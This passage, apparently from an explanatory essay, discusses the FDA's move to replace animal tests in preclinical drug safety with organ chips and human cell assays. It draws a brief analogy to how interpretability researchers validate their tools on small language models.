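Drug developers are also trying to study human responses more directly by replacing some animal tests with computer models or tests on human cells. Some use organs-on-chips, small devices in which human cells grow as fluid flows past them, as in the body. The FDA's April 2025 *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* sets a goal of making animal studies the exception in preclinical safety testing within three to five years.

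The agency is starting with antibodies. A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys, which can cost up to $50,000 each, so the animals alone could cost $7.2 million. After the TGN1412 trial, which the roadmap also cites, researchers developed tests that expose human blood cells to an antibody and measure the cytokines they release. Another test, a liver chip, correctly identified 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers (its sensitivity), but a developer would also need to know how often it wrongly rejects safe drugs.

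A year later, FDA (2026) reported that it had drafted guidance on reducing or eliminating monkey tests for antibodies and had qualified its first AI-based tool for drug development. According to FDA, the new regulations of September 2026 did not change the standard of evidence. The agency released them with a database of 25 examples of alternative methods in use. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* describes remaining difficulties in scaling up the new methods and getting countries to adopt consistent rules.

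Congress has also been considering a bill that would require the FDA to fully implement the 2022 law (Ripon Advance, *House advances Carter’s bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development*, 2026). The Senate passed one version in December 2025, and the House passed another in July 2026. According to Species Unite's *Despite Modernization Act FDA Still Requiring Animal Testing*, a campaign page updated that month, both chambers still had to pass the same text.

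One argument for keeping animal studies is that scientists need knowledge from animals to build and check the replacements. The FDA's plan partly reflects this. The agency encourages developers to submit results from the new methods alongside animal results, and it plans to build a public database of toxicity data from both animals and humans. Of the 86 works that Sueur reviewed, ten defended animal research, all with conditions. One argued that scientists have not yet validated alternatives for every purpose, and others argued that illnesses affecting several organs at once are hard to reproduce outside a living body. Sueur accepts that animals still have some value in such cases but thinks the main obstacles to replacing them are now institutional.

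Human-based tests are artificial in their own way. A liver chip contains human cells but not the rest of the body, while a monkey has a whole body of the wrong species. Interpretability researchers make a similar tradeoff when they run a frontier model on a few templated sentences, because they are testing the right network under artificial conditions.

Researchers still need animal data while they switch to other tests, but agreement with animal results isn't the right standard for judging those tests. A cell test that agreed perfectly with monkeys would have wrongly indicated that TGN1412 was safe for humans. Similarly, finding every known circuit in GPT-2 small is a useful first check of a new interpretability tool, but researchers still have to compare the tool's predictions with what happens when they intervene in a larger model.
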